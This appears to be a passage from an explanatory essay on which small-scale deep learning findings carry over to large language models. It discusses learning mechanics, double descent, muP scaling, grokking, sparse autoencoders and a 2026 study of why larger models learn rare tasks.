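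The third reply is weaker for edge cases than for research in general, because an edge case today may not be one in a few years. Scaling studies of language models show no double-descent bump, but one appeared when Hernandez's team repeated 0.1% of the training data about 100 times. Developers now repeat data more often than they did then.

### Learning mechanics and the Discretization Hypothesis

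Simon and colleagues expect more from simple settings. They argue that several lines of research, including solvable models, infinite limits and empirical laws such as scaling laws, are the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics. The theory would describe training through aggregate quantities such as loss and sharpness, and would have to make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They compare using infinite limits to using the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but works well for gas in an ordinary container.

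They base this comparison on what they call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. Similarly, when engineers solve an equation for heat flow on a computer, they divide space and time into a grid, and a finer grid gives a smaller error. Under the hypothesis, width and depth take the place of space and time, and a larger network has a smaller approximation error but takes more computation. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

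They do say that it would be falsified by evidence that finite size gives a general benefit that cannot be achieved any other way. Some results on the lazy regime may not be such evidence, even though they show a benefit from finite width. For example, the image classifiers that Vyas and colleagues trained did worse as they became very wide and approached their kernel limit. But a network scaled with μP keeps learning features at infinite width, so finite width may have helped only by avoiding the kernel limit.

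Large learning rates are a similar case. They improved accuracy in several comparisons with kernels, but Simon and colleagues cite 2025 work by Cohen's team, which found that full-batch training closely follows a continuous path with an added penalty on curvature. Adding that penalty directly could in principle give the same benefit. The hypothesis is very hard to falsify because an experimenter would have to rule out every other limit and every such penalty.

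*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) proves that the difference between a trained network with L layers and its continuous-depth limit shrinks as 1/√L, so quadrupling the number of layers would roughly halve it. The proof applies to linear networks, and convergence alone doesn't show that the limit performs better.

Simon and colleagues also expect learning mechanics to fail in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and they accept these failures in exchange for a simple theory. That seems reasonable, and grokking on a multiplication table may be such a case. But a theorist could excuse any failure by calling the case special afterwards. Simon and colleagues want the theory to include its own limits, which requires a way to identify the special cases in advance.

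### Replies to learning mechanics

Neither paper seems to have drawn a full-length published reply, but at least two forum posts respond to Simon and colleagues. In *Quick Paper Review*, a LessWrong post, the reviewer was more persuaded by the case that some theory will emerge than by the case that it will be useful or broad. The reviewer names μP and similar scaling rules as the notable exception, but adds that simple toy models are enough to derive much of μP. In the comments, the reviewer argues that toy models of superposition have been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one frontier laboratory uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production.

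The reviewer also reports hearing from engineers that academic theories of this kind haven't been useful for large language models. But the developers of several openly documented language models used variants of μP, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The use of sparse autoencoders in production also doesn't settle whether they find a model's real features.

In *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher in the area is much more sympathetic, but points out that limits help only if you pick the relevant ones. In the lazy regime, for example, the theorems are correct but the limit removes feature learning. The researcher also hasn't found a satisfying theory of data. One commenter on the LessWrong post thinks the lack of such a theory is the main gap, because sophisticated theories of training have been of so little use to developers of the largest models.

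None of these writers gives a rule for telling which small-scale findings will hold in large models. Five candidate rules recur in the evidence, and each has an exception.

### Does the small run have the same kind of data?

Double descent is the best example for this test. The peak appears after thousands of epochs on a small dataset but not in ordinary single-pass training. Hernandez's exception fits too, because the peak depends on how often the model sees each part of its data, and an average over the whole dataset can hide that.

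The edge of stability is a counterexample, because it carried over between very different kinds of training. Cohen's team found it in full-batch training on a small set of images, and most of Cai's language models also trained at the edge. The limit on sharpness doesn't depend on a gap between training and test performance, and matching the data seems to matter most for findings about that gap.

### Do the settings preserve the effect as the network grows?

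Some effects vanish in large networks because of how the experimenter scales the networks. At infinite width, feature learning disappears under the scaling in Jacot's kernel theorem but survives under μP. Anyone who had checked in 2018 whether the result depended on the scaling would have had reason to doubt that the lazy regime describes practical networks.

But settings that are right in the limit can be wrong in practice. Kosson's team, for example, got good transfer only with a form of weight decay that contradicts μP's theory. For depth, it isn't clear which limit is more important. Simon and colleagues describe two limits of infinite depth, one that multiplies each layer's contribution by 1/depth and one by 1/√depth, and transformers converge to qualitatively different solutions in the two. So this test can rule out a limit that removes the effect, but researchers still have to find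 the best settings by measurement.

### Does the effect need a special ingredient?

In their checklist for researchers, Jeffares and van der Schaar ask how synthetic the conditions for an edge case have to be. Grokking on handwritten digits required synthetic conditions, with a much smaller training set than usual and unusually large initial weights. They also cite Miller and colleagues (2023), who induced grokking by concealing information in how they encoded the data.

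An unusual ingredient in a toy model can also correspond to something that a large run has naturally. Wortsman's team needed very high learning rates to make small transformers fail in a way that larger ones do at lower rates. Similarly, the toy model of superposition needs features that are rarely active, and most topics are absent from most passages of text. A researcher therefore needs to ask what plays the ingredient's role in the large run. Wrong labels in an image dataset might correspond to text that is hard to fit, as Nakkiran's team suggested, but nobody has shown that such text produces a peak in ordinary pretraining.

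### Is the claim about a mechanism or a magnitude?

One possible distinction is that mechanisms carry over to large models but numbers don't. Induction heads fit this pattern, since they exist in both two-layer models and models with billions of parameters but seem to matter little for few-shot tasks in the larger ones.

By contrast, Wortsman fitted a curve to smaller models and predicted roughly the right size for the attention scores of a 4.8-billion-parameter model. The claim that language models learn from a prompt by running gradient descent is about a mechanism, and it has little support outside toy regression tasks.

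This matters for learning mechanics, which depends on numerical predictions. The numbers that failed often came from one kind of small model. For instance, the gradient noise scale worked for single-layer language models but was far too low for OLMo. By contrast, Wortsman's curve came from several model sizes and was extended only to the next size. Even a trend across sizes becomes unreliable if extended too far, as Lourie's team found when their fitted scaling laws diverged away from the data. Simon and colleagues accept that no theory can yet reliably predict scaling-law exponents in realistic settings before anyone measures them.

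### Has anyone measured the mechanism in the large model?

Direct measurement is the strongest test if it includes an intervention. Anthropic's experiment with the Texas latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good example, though it covers a single prompt.

Observation without a control is much weaker evidence, even in a large model. Heap's team found that, in larger models, sparse autoencoders got similar automatic explanation scores whether the weights were trained or random, so the scores alone don't show that the autoencoders found what a model learned. The prime-number example has the same flaw, because a quantity can track an effect closely without being related to its cause.

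### A toy experiment with a larger check built in

Most of the findings above were not checked in large models until years later. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) reported both a toy-model finding and a check in large models in one paper, *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They wanted to know why large models learn some tasks that small ones never do, including tasks that a small model has the capacity to represent.

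Their toy network learns a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some much more common than others, and all the tasks share one layer of N units. Each task depends on several directions in the input, some more important than others. They proved that the best network keeps the N directions with the highest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the direction

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the importance of each task's j-th direction is 1/j². If a direction's utility is its task's frequency times its importance, the common task's first five directions have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's first has 0.05. A network with four units uses all of them for the common task, and a fifth unit would go to the rare task.

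They also proposed why rare tasks are hard to learn by gradient descent. In a narrow network, updates from common tasks overwrite what the network learned from one rare example before the next arrives. A wide network has already learned the common tasks well, so their gradients are weak and the rare task's updates accumulate.

For the larger check, they trained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining data and inserted examples of two invented tasks. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. They used 100 randomly chosen tokens as the symbols and kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing. The insertion rate ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. They then tested the toy model's predictions at three levels:

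- **Loss:** Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies. On the comparison task, inserting the same number of examples in larger but less frequent groups raised the loss, as it should if the model forgets between groups.
- **Representations:** The hidden order of the tokens and the waves that solve modular addition were both more clearly present in larger models.
- **Gradients:** For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they measured how much the gradient from ordinary text lined up with the task's own gradient. The cosine similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in a 20-million-parameter model, which they attribute to random collisions. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was close to zero, with a spread of 0.02.

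The gradient measurement is especially useful because it tests the proposed cause, while the loss only shows the outcome. But it still compares models of different sizes. A stronger test would reduce the interference in a small model and check whether it then learns the rare task. In the language models, Huang and colleagues varied only how frequent tasks were, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They didn't test models above 4 billion parameters. They present their account as a partial explanation, alongside differences in what models can represent and how efficiently they use data.

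The larger models also grokked modular addition when it was frequent enough in training, even though they were learning from ordinary text at the same time. This fits the rule that grokking needs many passes over a small dataset, the conditions in which Power's team first saw it. There were only 5,000 training pairs, so at 1,000 addition examples per batch, each pair would recur about every five batches, or about 10,000 times in a run of 50,000 steps.

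### What a developer can check before the run

Before starting a large run, a developer can compare its data with the toy model's by using the training plan to work out the number of tokens per parameter and, for any repeated subset, the number of repeats and of distinct tokens per parameter. Testing for a special ingredient takes only small runs with and without it, plus a judgment about what might replace it at scale. Training at several small widths can show whether an effect shrinks as the network grows, though Huang's results suggest that some tasks will appear only in larger models.

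Classifying a claim as one about mechanism or magnitude takes no computation, but it doesn't predict much by itself. For a magnitude, a developer can fit a trend across small models beforehand but can learn whether it holds only by training the large one. Sometimes the early steps of that training are enough. In Wortsman's experiments, attention scores at step 2,000 of 100,000 already identified runs that would diverge.

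Researchers can measure a mechanism in the large model only once that model is at least partly trained. They also need access to the weights, which outsiders don't have for most of the strongest models. To study how the mechanism formed, they need enough checkpoints saved during training, which Olsson's team lacked for some of its large models.
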